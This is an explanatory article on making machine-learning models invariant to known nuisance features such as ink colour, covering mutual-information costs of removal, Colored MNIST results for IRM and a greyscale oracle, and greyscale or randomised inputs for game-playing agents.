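# Removing known nuisance features, such as colour, to make machine-learning models robust to distribution shift

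## What a nuisance feature is and how a model can be made to ignore it

A machine that sorts mail by reading handwritten postcodes should read a 7 as a 7 whether the ink is blue or black. Machine-learning researchers call the ink's colour a nuisance feature, meaning a property of the input that can vary without changing the correct answer. The lighting in a street photograph is usually a nuisance feature too, as is the hiss of a particular microphone in a recording of birdsong.

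Nuisance features cause errors when a model depends on them and their relationship to the label changes. Suppose the machine learns from photographs of digits on envelopes from one post office, each labelled with the correct digit. Suppose also that a local firm writes its addresses in blue ink and sends many letters to districts whose postcodes contain many 7s. Blue ink then has a spurious correlation with the label 7, meaning a link that holds in the training data but need not hold elsewhere. At another post office, which does not handle the firm's letters, blue ink no longer goes with 7, and the machine makes errors it did not make before. Such a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift. Researchers measure its effect by comparing accuracy on new data from the training setting (in-distribution accuracy) with accuracy on data from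 a shifted setting (out-of-distribution accuracy).

The designer wants the model to be invariant to the nuisance feature, meaning that its output stays the same when the feature changes. There are simple ways to achieve this if the designer knows beforehand which feature will change. For colour, one of the simplest is to convert every photograph to greyscale. Without that knowledge, the training procedure has to identify from the data which features to ignore, which is much harder.

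### Irrelevant to the task, informative in the training data

Definitions differ on whether a nuisance must be statistically independent of the label. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, require that it is. They define a nuisance $n$ as something that affects the input $x$ but satisfies $I(y;n)=0$, where $y$ is the label and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A representation $z$ (any set of numbers that a model computes from the input) is invariant to $n$ if $I(z;n)=0$. When the nuisance is a simple transformation $g$, such as a rotation, and a deterministic function $f$ computes the representation, the condition becomes $f(g\cdot x)=f(x)$ for every $g$.

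Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, instead start from a nuisance that predicts the label. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass and penguins near snow, so the background is a good guide to the animal, but not when a cow is photographed somewhere else. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) similarly defines nuisances as features whose relationship with the label changes across settings such as time and place.

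The two usages are compatible because a feature can be independent of the label in the world but not in the training sample. Ink colour is nearly independent of the digit across all the mail in a country, but not in the sample from one post office, so it is irrelevant to the task but informative in the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formalises this by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none.

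Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the training data and includes no measure against distribution shift. The model can use any feature that lowers this error, whether it is the shape of a digit or the colour of its ink. According to *Shortcut Invariance* (2025), networks tend to settle on simple correlations, and standard training relies on the spurious feature when it predicts the training labels better than the relevant one. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to say whether a person's hair is blond. The collection contains very few blond men, so models typically use whether the person is a man to predict hair colour.

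An example from Puli and colleagues shows how badly a model can fail when the relationship between nuisance and label changes. The label $y$ is a random number with mean 0. The nuisance $z$ equals $a\cdot y$ plus noise, where $a$ depends on the setting. The model has to predict $y$ from two measurements, $x_1 = y - z$ plus noise and $x_2 = y + z$ plus noise. In the training setting $a = 1$, so $y$ cancels out of $x_1$, while $x_2$ is close to $2y$. A model fitted to these data therefore relies on $x_2$. When $a = -1$, $y$ cancels out of $x_2$ instead, so $x_2$, which the model relies on, is only noise. Puli and colleagues prove that the best predictor for the training setting does worse here than one that ignores the input (they score predictors by how far their probabilities lie from the true ones). Yet $x_1 + x_2$ equals $2y$ plus noise for every value of $a$. A designer who knew how $z$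 enters the measurements could give the model only this sum, and the shift would do no harm.

In-distribution accuracy can fail to reveal that a model will do badly under distribution shift. Across many models and datasets, it rises and falls with out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern called accuracy-on-the-line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found conditions that break this pattern. They took satellite images in which the geographic region correlated with the label, added label noise with probability 0.5, and trained more than 400 models in various configurations. Among models that fitted the noisy labels perfectly, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The two rose together when the labels were clean and, more weakly, when the models did not fit the noisy labels perfectly. The spurious correlation therefore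 produced the reversal only when some labels were wrong and the model memorised them.

### New values and changed correlations

The sorting machine may one day meet green ink, which no training envelope had. Or it may meet the same blue and black as before, with blue now more common on 1s than on 7s. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call the arrival of unseen values diversity shift and the change in a feature's relation to the label correlation shift. They give a formula for each. Let $p$ stand for probabilities in the training setting and $q$ for probabilities in the new one, and let $z$ be a value of the features that do not determine the label (an aeroplane is an aeroplane, they note, whatever its colour). Then

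$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac12 \int_{\text{one}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac12 \int_{\text{both}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz,$$

where "one" marks the values that occur in only one of the settings and "both" the values that occur in both. Each quantity lies between 0 and 1. The square root keeps features that hardly ever appear from weighing much.

For example, suppose the training ink is half blue and half black, and the new ink is half black and half green. Blue and green each occur in only one setting, so $D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac12(0.5+0.5) = 0.5$. Now suppose instead that both settings have blue and black ink in equal parts, and the only digits are 1 and 7. In training, a blue digit is a 7 with probability 0.9 and a black digit is a 7 with probability 0.1. In the new setting, these probabilities are swapped. Then $D_{\text{div}}$ is 0 and $D_{\text{cor}}$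 is 0.8.

The distinction matters because a remedy for unseen values may do nothing about a reversed correlation. In 2021, Ye and colleagues compared standard training with 15 algorithms designed for out-of-distribution generalisation, and most of these beat standard training on at most one of the two kinds of dataset. On four datasets where unseen values dominate, standard training averaged 70.5% and the best alternative averaged 71.1%. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the taxonomy and describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, which is what statisticians call a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label unchanged. Deleting colour deals with both unseen inks and reversed correlations, since a model without colour can respond to neither.

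### Routes to invariance

Designers have five main ways to keep a known nuisance feature out of a model's answers. For the sorting machine they would look roughly like this:

- Removal deletes the feature before the model receives the input: convert every photograph to greyscale.
- Normalisation maps every input to one standard value of the feature: redraw all ink in the same shade of black.
- Randomisation varies the feature at random during training, so that it stops predicting the label: repaint each training digit in a new random colour every time it comes up. Applied to existing data, this also goes by the name augmentation.
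- An invariant architecture has the property by construction: if the angle of the envelope is the nuisance, run the network on all four quarter-turns of the image and average the outputs.
- A penalty on internal representations discourages the network from encoding the feature: let a second network guess the ink colour from the first network's internal features, and add to the first network's training loss whenever the guesses are good.

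Removal guarantees invariance only in the sense that two images must get the same output if they are identical after the deletion. Greyscale conversion discards hue but keeps brightness, so a yellow 7 still comes out paler than a navy one, and the model may treat them differently. Normalisation gives the same guarantee only to the extent that its mapping is exact. In practice, software has to estimate the original colour from the image, which leaves some error.

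An invariant architecture guarantees invariance to the transformations its designer built in. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) observes that averaging over four rotations trivially leaves zero variation between them, whatever the data. However, Achille and Soatto point out that while architecture handles simple geometric changes well, networks still have to learn invariance to more complex, dataset-specific nuisances.

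Randomisation encourages invariance but does not guarantee it. Training on augmented data leads to a truly invariant function under special conditions, such as a convex loss, that deep networks generally don't meet. In the experiments of *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, augmented networks gave much the same output across rotations of images like those in their training data. On out-of-distribution images, how much the output varied across rotations differed far more from one training run to the next.

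Experiments disagree somewhat on how much learned invariance survives a distribution shift. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023), the test data shifted gradually from images of digits to images of clothing. Invariance learned through augmentation deteriorated rapidly, even under slight drift. Models with built-in invariance held up under substantial drift, as did models trained with a penalty for non-invariance, although a penalty guarantees invariance no more than augmentation does. The results in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) are more favourable to augmentation. Networks kept some rotation invariance on shifted data, and the gap between them and networks with built-in invariance was small compared with their lead over networks with random weights. The paper still suggests building invariance in as the safer choice where it is critical.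 *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) attributes most of the invariance in its models to the variety of the data and little to augmentation, except for translation. All this work predates 2025 and mainly concerns geometric changes, so it is weak evidence about colour.

Randomisation has other drawbacks. The designer must know of the shift and be able to simulate it. This is easy for the colour of a digit, but according to *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023), most real shifts are too complex to identify, let alone simulate. Heavier randomisation also makes the model harder to train. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting and collecting reward. With heavy randomisation, the agent often needs much more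 experience.

Penalties come in several forms. Achille and Soatto study a general one, which charges the network for all the information that its representation keeps about the input:

$$\mathcal{L} = H(y\mid z) + \beta\, I(z;x).$$

Here $H(y\mid z)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once $z$ is known, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If $z$ keeps everything that the input contains about the label, then $I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y)$. The right-hand side is the information $z$ keeps about the input beyond what the label needs, so shrinking this excess removes information about the nuisance $n$. But the argument depends on defining $n$ as independent of the label. If ink colour predicts the training labels beyond what shape does, it counts as information about the label, and the penalty does not remove it.

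A penalty that specifically targets ink colour removes it from the representation. But when colour and digit are correlated in the training data, a representation with no trace of colour cannot identify the digit perfectly. The method in *Shortcut Invariance* instead leaves the feature in the representation and trains the classifier to be insensitive to it, without requiring labels that mark the shortcut.

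### What removal requires and what it costs

Guaranteed invariance is worth having only if the remaining input can still do the job. For this the relation between the label and the remaining input has to be stable. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, write the requirement as

$$P(Y\mid h(X), e) = P(Y\mid h(X)),$$

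where $X$ is the input, $h(X)$ is what remains of it after processing, $Y$ is the label and $e$ is the environment, such as the weather, lighting and place. Given the remaining input, the environment must make no further difference to the label. Their example is a picture of a dog on grass. Photograph the same dog in a studio, in front of a green screen, with the same wind and light. The dog looks as it did before, and the background now holds no clue to the animal, so the dog's appearance is all that a predictor can use. If the model may face environments like this one, a predictor that uses appearance alone is the right one to have.

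Koyama and Yamaguchi also describe when this fails. If the model will only be used on animals in their natural habitats, the background always adds information and ignoring it is a mistake. If some photographs were taken in complete darkness, the equation fails for the animal's appearance and no reasonable solution exists. A more common failure is probably that the designer removes one feature but something else changes as well. For example, *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* notes that a new hospital brings a different population of patients, with different ages and accompanying illnesses.

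Stability alone is a weak requirement, because even a blank image meets it when each label is equally common in every environment. Koyama and Yamaguchi therefore look for the feature with the most information about the label among all those that satisfy the equation. For removal, this means that the deleted part should contain little information about the label that the remaining part doesn't also contain.

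One can state the loss exactly. Write $C$ for the removed feature and $S$ for what remains, and score the model by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct label. The average log loss of a model that uses only $S$ equals $H(Y\mid S)$ plus a term for how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones. As *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) sets out, ideal training brings that second term to zero, so the best achievable loss is $H(Y\mid S)$. With $C$ available as well, the best achievable loss is $H(Y\mid S,C)$. The cost of removal is the difference:

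$$H(Y\mid S) - H(Y\mid S,C) = I(Y;C\mid S).$$

This is the conditional mutual information between the label and the removed feature, given the rest. It measures how much information the colour adds about the digit once everything else in the image is known. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves the same identity for the expected gain from adding a feature. *MinShap* (2026) proves that this quantity is zero exactly when the label is independent of $C$ given $S$.

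Suppose a model must distinguish 1s from 7s, which occur equally often. In 90% of images the shape determines the digit, and the rest are scrawls that are equally likely to be either. In the training data 90% of the 7s are blue and 90% of the 1s are black, including among the scrawls. Colour looks very informative on its own, since $I(Y;C)$ is 0.53 bits of a possible 1, but shape already supplies most of that information, and colour helps only with the scrawls. $H(Y\mid S)$ is 0.1 bits and $H(Y\mid S,C)$ is 0.047 bits, so removing colour raises the lowest achievable log loss by 0.053 bits. The best model with colour reaches 99% accuracy, and the best model without it reaches 95%. If the colours are swapped at another post office, the model with colour gets 90% of the scrawls wrong, so its accuracy drops to 91% and its log loss rises to 0.30 bits, while the model without colour stays at 95%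 and 0.1 bits.

$I(Y;C)$ alone is not enough to judge a feature, because the conditional mutual information can be larger or smaller. For example, the task might be to say whether two cards, each red or black at random, have the same colour. The left card's colour doesn't help predict the answer by itself, but both colours together determine it.

The value also depends on the data used to compute it. The 0.053 bits above come entirely from the spurious correlation, and the value would be zero at a post office where ink colour is unrelated to the digit. The relevant value is the one for the settings where the model will be used. Designers seldom have data from those settings, so they have to argue from what they know about the task.

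*Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) studies the same increase in loss under other loss functions. This increase, called the excess minimum risk, is the lowest loss achievable from a degraded input minus the lowest achievable from the full input, and it is never negative. An ideal predictor therefore gains nothing from removal unless the distribution shifts, though a real model may also gain because it learns from limited data. The paper generalises an earlier bound based on mutual information. For the error rate, that earlier bound is $\sqrt{I/2}$, where $I = I(Y;C\mid S)$ is measured in nats instead of bits. For the scrawled digits it is about 0.14, so removal could lower accuracy by at most 14 percentage points. The actual drop is four points, so the bound can be loose.

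### Features that vary between settings and still matter

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, explain why deleting every feature that varies between domains goes too far. A domain is one source of data, such as a single hospital or camera. The researchers classify features by whether they bear on the label and whether they vary between domains. Their main example is a set of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, where the task is to name the species.

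| | Similar in every domain | Varies between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Bears on the label | The animal itself | The habitat in the background |
| Does not bear on the label | The direction in which the animal faces | Details of the background, such as two trees or three |

Habitat varies between cameras, but it helps identify the animal at all of them, since a wild African elephant is very unlikely to turn up in a Guatemalan forest. When the animal is blurred or half hidden, habitat may be the best evidence available. So $I(Y;C\mid S)$ is large if $C$ is the whole background and close to zero if $C$ is only the number of trees. Gao and colleagues randomised only the features in the lower right cell, and out-of-domain performance rose on all three of their datasets.

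Their analysis also explains how the number of trees comes to predict a species. Across all possible cameras, tree count and species are independent. But a training set contains a limited number of cameras, each with one background and its own mix of animals, so some accidental pairing of trees and species is almost certain. Adding more cameras helps, as does removing or randomising the background detail, but adding more photographs from the same cameras does not, because they repeat the same pairing.

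Kirk and colleagues advise removing colour from the visual input before the agent processes anything, if colour will differ between training and use and is irrelevant to the task. They count this as a way of encoding an inductive bias, an assumption built into a model or its training that favours some solutions over others before any data arrive. For designers who know less about what will change, the alternatives they list are to apply general pressure towards simpler models, or to train in many environments and rely on the differences among them matching those the model will meet in use. They argue that no policy can generalise to arbitrary environments, so some assumption about what will change is necessary. They add that simple changes like removing colour tend not to get their own papers but remain important in real applications.

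## Coloured digits: a greyscale model against methods that must discover the invariance

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced a test called Colored MNIST. It adds colour to MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, so that colour predicts the label well during training but misleads afterwards. They compared a network that receives greyscale images with one that receives colour and has to learn from the data that colour is unreliable. Because they set every correlation themselves, one can calculate what each kind of model ought to score before training anything.

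### How the test works

Every image goes through three steps:

1. The digit determines a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. A random draw flips this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. The image becomes red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that with probability $p$ it gets the other colour.

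The value of $p$ is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. Colour therefore agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Shape (which half of the digits the image belongs to) agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three environments. No new colours appear in the test, so this is purely a correlation shift.

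Standard training pools the two training environments. If they are equally large, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images. The draws for the label and the colour are independent, which gives four cases:

| | Colour agrees with the label | Colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with the label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape disagrees | 21.25% | 3.75% |

The two cues point to different labels in 32.5% of training images. In these conflicts, colour is right more often than shape (21.25% of all images against 11.25%), so the best rule for the training data always follows colour. It scores 85% in training and 10% in the test. Shape affects only the rule's confidence, which is 94% when the cues agree and 65% when they conflict.

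The cost of removing colour, measured as before by conditional mutual information, is

$$I(Y;C\mid S) = h(0.325) - h(0.15) = 0.91 - 0.61 = 0.30 \text{ bits},$$

where $h(q)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $q$. The event in the first term is a conflict between colour and shape, and in the second a conflict between colour and label. Without colour, the lowest achievable log loss on the training distribution rises from 0.51 to 0.81 bits. In the test environment, the model that was ideal for training has a log loss of 1.99 bits, about twice that of a coin toss, while the ideal model without colour stays at 0.81.

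Colour is still informative in the test environment. Anyone who knew about the reversal could read red as 0 and green as 1 and score 90%. But the training data contain no evidence that the correlation will reverse, so a model trained on them cannot use this information.

### Results, and why the greyscale model is an "oracle"

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks ten times for each method and reported the average accuracy. The table adds the colour rule calculated above.

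| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow colour (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Greyscale images, standard training | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Always follow shape (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

The network with standard training scores 87.4% in training, although no rule can average more than 85% on new images from those environments. The extra 2.4 points probably come from memorising individual training images whose colour disagrees with their label. Memorising exceptions would also make the network follow colour less strictly, which may be why it scores 17.1% on the test rather than 10%.

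The greyscale model comes within two points of the ceiling using the same standard training, with only the input changed. Its test accuracy of 73.0% corresponds to placing about 96% of the digits in the correct half, since $0.75 \times 0.96 + 0.25 \times 0.04 = 0.73$. Most of its errors therefore come from the flipped labels, which no model could predict.

The paper calls the greyscale model an oracle but doesn't define the word. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), describes the model as "perfectly invariant by construction" because preprocessing removes colour from every image. This holds only if the conversion leaves red and green digits equally bright. The paper ends with a dialogue between two students, one of whom contrasts IRM, which discovers unknown invariances from data, with architectures and data augmentation, which enforce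 known ones. The greyscale model belongs with the latter, because its input was chosen by someone who already knew which feature would fail. In the table, it serves as a benchmark for how well a discovery method could do if it worked perfectly, not as a proposed method. But a designer who knows that colour will change can simply use the greyscale model, and no other model trained in the experiment did better in the test.

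According to the paper, the oracle outperforms IRM "only slightly", which seems generous to IRM. The gap is six points, where guessing scores 50% and the ceiling is 75%. IRM's results also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points against 0.4. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the IRM researchers tried random training settings for IRM and kept the network with the best worst-case accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment. For standard training, they chose the settings arbitrarily. A designer who has no data from the new setting cannot tune a model that way, so IRM's 66.9% is probably optimistic.

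### How IRM looks for the invariance

IRM needs training data from at least two environments and a record of which environment each example came from. The common practice of shuffling data destroys that record. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the handwriting data behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST shuffled the data so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

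The method divides the model into a representation $\Phi$, which computes features from the image, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It minimises the total error on the condition that the same classifier is the best possible one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

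Here $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. If the representation keeps only colour, the best classifier gives a red image the label 1 with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. No single classifier is best in both, so colour fails the condition. If the representation keeps only shape, the corresponding probability is 0.75 in both environments and the condition holds. This is close to Koyama and Yamaguchi's requirement that the environment give no further information about the label once the features are known.

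Checking the condition exactly means solving one optimisation problem inside another, which is impractical for neural networks. The experiments therefore used an approximation called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\| \nabla_{w\mid w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

In this version, $\Phi$ produces the prediction and $w$ is the number 1. The gradient measures whether scaling all predictions slightly up or down would lower the error in environment $e$. If it would, the training objective adds a penalty with weight $\lambda$.

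A small calculation shows how the penalty separates colour from shape. Suppose the label, the colour and the shape each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, and the error is half the squared difference between prediction and label. In the pooled data, the best prediction from colour alone is 0.7 times the colour. Its gradient is $+0.07$ where colour is right 80% of the time, because the predictions are overconfident there, and $-0.07$ where colour is right 90% of the time, because they are underconfident. The best prediction from shape alone is 0.5 times the shape, and its gradient is zero in both environments. With a large enough $\lambda$, the shape predictor therefore has the lower penalised loss, although its error on the training data is higher.

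Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds the right invariance for linear models if the environments are varied enough and their number grows with the size of the representation. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as the networks in this test. Two environments were enough in their experiments.

### When IRM misses the invariance

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, so that they could solve it exactly. With the original percentages and a very large $\lambda$, IRMv1's condition correctly gives a predictor that uses shape and ignores colour. The researchers then made shape the more reliable cue. It agreed with the label 90% of the time, while colour agreed 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. With these percentages, even standard training follows shape whenever the two cues conflict,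 but IRMv1's condition led to a predictor that relied more on colour. When colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the squared-error losses were 0.18 for the predictor that uses shape alone, 0.28 for standard training and 0.38 for IRMv1's solution.

The reason is that IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, and a predictor that uses colour can pass this check. Let the prediction be $w_1$ times the shape plus $w_2$ times the colour. Let $a$ be the average product of shape and label, which is 0.8 when shape is right 90% of the time, and let $b_e$ be the same quantity for colour in environment $e$. The gradient is zero when

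$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1 a + w_2 b_e.$$

This can hold in two environments with different values of $b_e$ only if the terms containing $b_e$ cancel, so $w_2(2aw_1 - 1) = 0$. One solution is $w_2 = 0$, which ignores colour. The other is $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, for which the equation gives $w_2 = \pm\sqrt{1/2 - 1/(4a^2)}$. In the example, these weights are 0.625 for shape and 0.33 for colour. If colour disagrees with the label less than about 28% of the time in every training environment, adding more environments does not help, because the solution that uses colour still has the lower training error.

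The square root is real only if $a^2 > 1/2$. If shape agrees with the label more often than not, the false solutions therefore exist only when the two disagree less than 14.6% of the time. For logistic loss, the usual choice in classification, Kamath and colleagues found a limit of about 7.7%. Colored MNIST flips 25% of labels, well above both limits, so the false solutions don't exist there. This heavy label noise is part of why IRMv1 succeeds on the test. In plenty of real tasks, a stable feature is right more than 93% of the time, and IRMv1 is then not guaranteed to find it.

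The failure was milder in trained networks. With squared error and random training settings, IRMv1 clearly beat standard training on the original test. But the network that best met IRMv1's training objective did notably worse in the test than one that always predicts zero, so a designer without test data would have picked a bad model. On the version where shape is more reliable, IRMv1 and standard training performed about equally, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse.

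Limited data also cause difficulty for IRMv1, because in a finite sample even shape will not agree with the label equally often in every environment. When Kamath and colleagues changed the percentages of three environments by half a point or less to imitate sampling error, the only solution that strictly satisfied IRMv1's condition was to predict zero for every image. A moderate $\lambda$ avoids this, but they knew of no principled way to choose its value, and greyscale conversion has no comparable setting.

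### When colour is the stable feature

Kamath and colleagues also gave colour the stable relation to the label and shape the unstable one. In the two-bit version, this changes only the names of the variables. With the original percentages exchanged, colour agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, while shape agrees 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test. An ideal greyscale model would follow shape and score 85% on average in training and 10% in the test. A model that used only colour would score 75% in both.

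Greyscale conversion thus fails as badly in the swapped test as standard training does in the original, and its training accuracy does not reveal the failure. By conditional mutual information computed on the pooled training data, colour adds 0.30 bits beyond shape in the original test, and shape adds 0.10 bits beyond colour. In the swapped test, shape adds 0.30 bits and colour adds 0.10. A designer who deleted whichever feature added less would therefore delete the stable feature in both tests.

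Comparing the environments is more useful. In the original test, red images have the label 1 about 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the swapped version, both figures are 75%. A designer who already suspects colour, and has a record of which environment each image came from, can quickly count these labels before deleting colour. But two environments may happen to agree, so the count cannot prove that colour will remain stable elsewhere.

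The trained networks showed no reliable advantage for IRM in the swapped test, even though IRM doesn't assume that colour is the nuisance. Kamath and colleagues built a network that processes the greyscale image and the colour in separate branches, which brings it closer to the two-bit version. With squared error, IRMv1 did worse than standard training most clearly in this network when colour was the stable feature.

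### Later results and other data

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) repeated the original test and found that IRMv1's result depended heavily on how its condition was enforced. With the usual penalty, it averaged 73% in training and 23% in the test, and both figures varied widely between runs. With a different optimisation method, the augmented Lagrangian, it averaged 64% and 66%. Standard training scored 85% and 10%, exactly the scores a model would get by following the colour rule.

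MRI-v1 requires the average product of prediction and label to be the same in every environment. In the two-bit version this average is $w_1a + w_2b_e$, so when $b_e$ changes, it stays constant only if $w_2 = 0$. This removes the false solutions of IRMv1. But MRI assumes that the labels and the stable features have the same distribution in every environment, which IRM does not. With the augmented Lagrangian, MRI-v1 scored 66% in training and 65% in the test.

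Huh and Baidya also report an oracle, but they randomise colour instead of removing it, training a network on images whose colour is unrelated to the label. It scored 74% in both training and test, about the same as the greyscale model of Arjovsky and colleagues. Its training log loss was 0.82 bits, against 0.52 for standard training on the original data. The 0.30-bit difference matches the calculated increase in loss from giving up colour.

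IRMv1 and MRI-v1 were about equally accurate in the test when both used the augmented Lagrangian, but IRMv1's log loss was 1.00 bits, no better than a coin toss, and MRI-v1's was 0.92. Accuracy can hide a dependence on colour. Any two-bit predictor that gives shape more weight than colour makes the same choices as one that ignores colour, so it scores 75% in every environment even if its confidence varies with colour.

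The greyscale model's advantage depends on how far the correlation between colour and label shifts. A model that predicts from colour alone is right as often as colour agrees with the label, so it beats the 75% ceiling for shape wherever that agreement exceeds 75%. If agreement in the test environment had been 80%, as in one of the training environments, removing colour would have lowered accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues chose a reversal to 10%, which makes reliance on colour easy to detect but isn't evidence of how often such reversals occur in practice. Colour is also unusually easy to remove from Colored MNIST, because a single known operation deletes it entirely and leaves the digit's shape intact.

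The methods that discover invariances have had less success on photographs. Huh and Baidya found no significant improvement over standard training from either IRM or MRI on two photographic collections, one of which, Terra Incognita, varies the natural background. They suggest that both methods need similar inputs to occur in every environment. Colored MNIST meets this condition because every digit appears in both colours in every environment, but photographs from places with different backgrounds may not. Kamath and colleagues also cite a comparison by Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, in which standard training with current networks and data augmentation performed as well as the best methods designed for new domains.

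## Agents in games and simulators: grey frames, random colours and hidden clocks

Agents that learn to play video games from the screen have used greyscale images since at least 2013, six years before Colored MNIST. Their designers chose greyscale to save computation, and any protection against new colours was a by-product.

### Grey frames in Atari games

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network called DQN on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The network estimates how much reward will follow each possible joystick action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Before a frame reaches the network, software converts it from colour to grey, shrinks it from 210×160 to 110×84 pixels and crops it to an 84×84 square around the playing area. The network receives the last four frames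 together.

Mnih and colleagues preprocess raw frames to make the input smaller, because working with raw frames is computationally demanding. A colour frame contains 100,800 numbers, three for each pixel, and the final grey frame has 7,056. Greyscale accounts for a factor of three in this fourteenfold reduction, and shrinking and cropping account for the rest. The 2015 *Nature* version of DQN also keeps only the brightness of each frame to save computation and memory. The 2013 agents were trained and tested on the same graphics, so we can't tell from their scores whether grey frames help when colours change.

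The practice and its justification have both lasted. *Learning to Play* (2026) still explains DQN's preprocessing by the cost of processing full frames. The Atari agents in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) receive 84×84 grey images, in which the brightness of a pixel is

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,$$

where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are the amounts of red, green and blue. Two colours with the same $Y$ become the same grey. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, pure red has a brightness of 76, and so does a medium green with $G = 130$. An agent that had to collect red objects and avoid green ones of the same shape could therefore lose the only cue it needed. DQN used the same preprocessing for all seven games, whatever colour meant in each.

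Shrinking the image can also delete details the agent needs. In the game Venture, a small bright dot represents the player, and ordinary shrinking would smooth it away. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* therefore describes an extra step for this game, which keeps the brightest pixel of each 2×2 block before the final resizing.

### Random colours from a random layer

In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to train agents to cope with unfamiliar backgrounds and objects by placing a layer with random weights between the screen and the agent's network. This layer replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the colours in the 3×3 block around it, using the same weights across the whole image. The training program draws new weights at every iteration, so colours and fine textures keep changing while objects stay where they are. The image passes through unchanged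 with probability 0.1, because training on distorted images alone can be too difficult.

The training objective also includes a penalty on the agent's internal features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}(f(s)) + \beta\,\|h(f(s)) - h(s)\|^2.$$

Here $s$ is the image, $f$ is the random layer and $h$ gives the features just before the network's output. The first term trains the agent to earn reward from the distorted image. The second, which Lee and colleagues call feature matching, penalises differences between the features of the distorted image and those of the original. They set its weight $\beta$ to 0.002. After training, the agent averages its action probabilities over ten random versions of each image.

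The main test was CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin at the far right of a level without hitting obstacles or falling into pits. Agents trained on one level with one background and were then tested on the same level with 26 new backgrounds. All agents used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

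| Training method | Seen background | Unseen backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 100% | 34.6% |
| Greyscale | 100% | 26.9% |
| Cutout (random coloured boxes over the image) | 100% | 41.9% |
| Colour jitter (random brightness, contrast and saturation) | 100% | 43.1% |
| Random layer | 95.0% | 76.7% |
| Random layer with feature matching | 100% | 78.1% |

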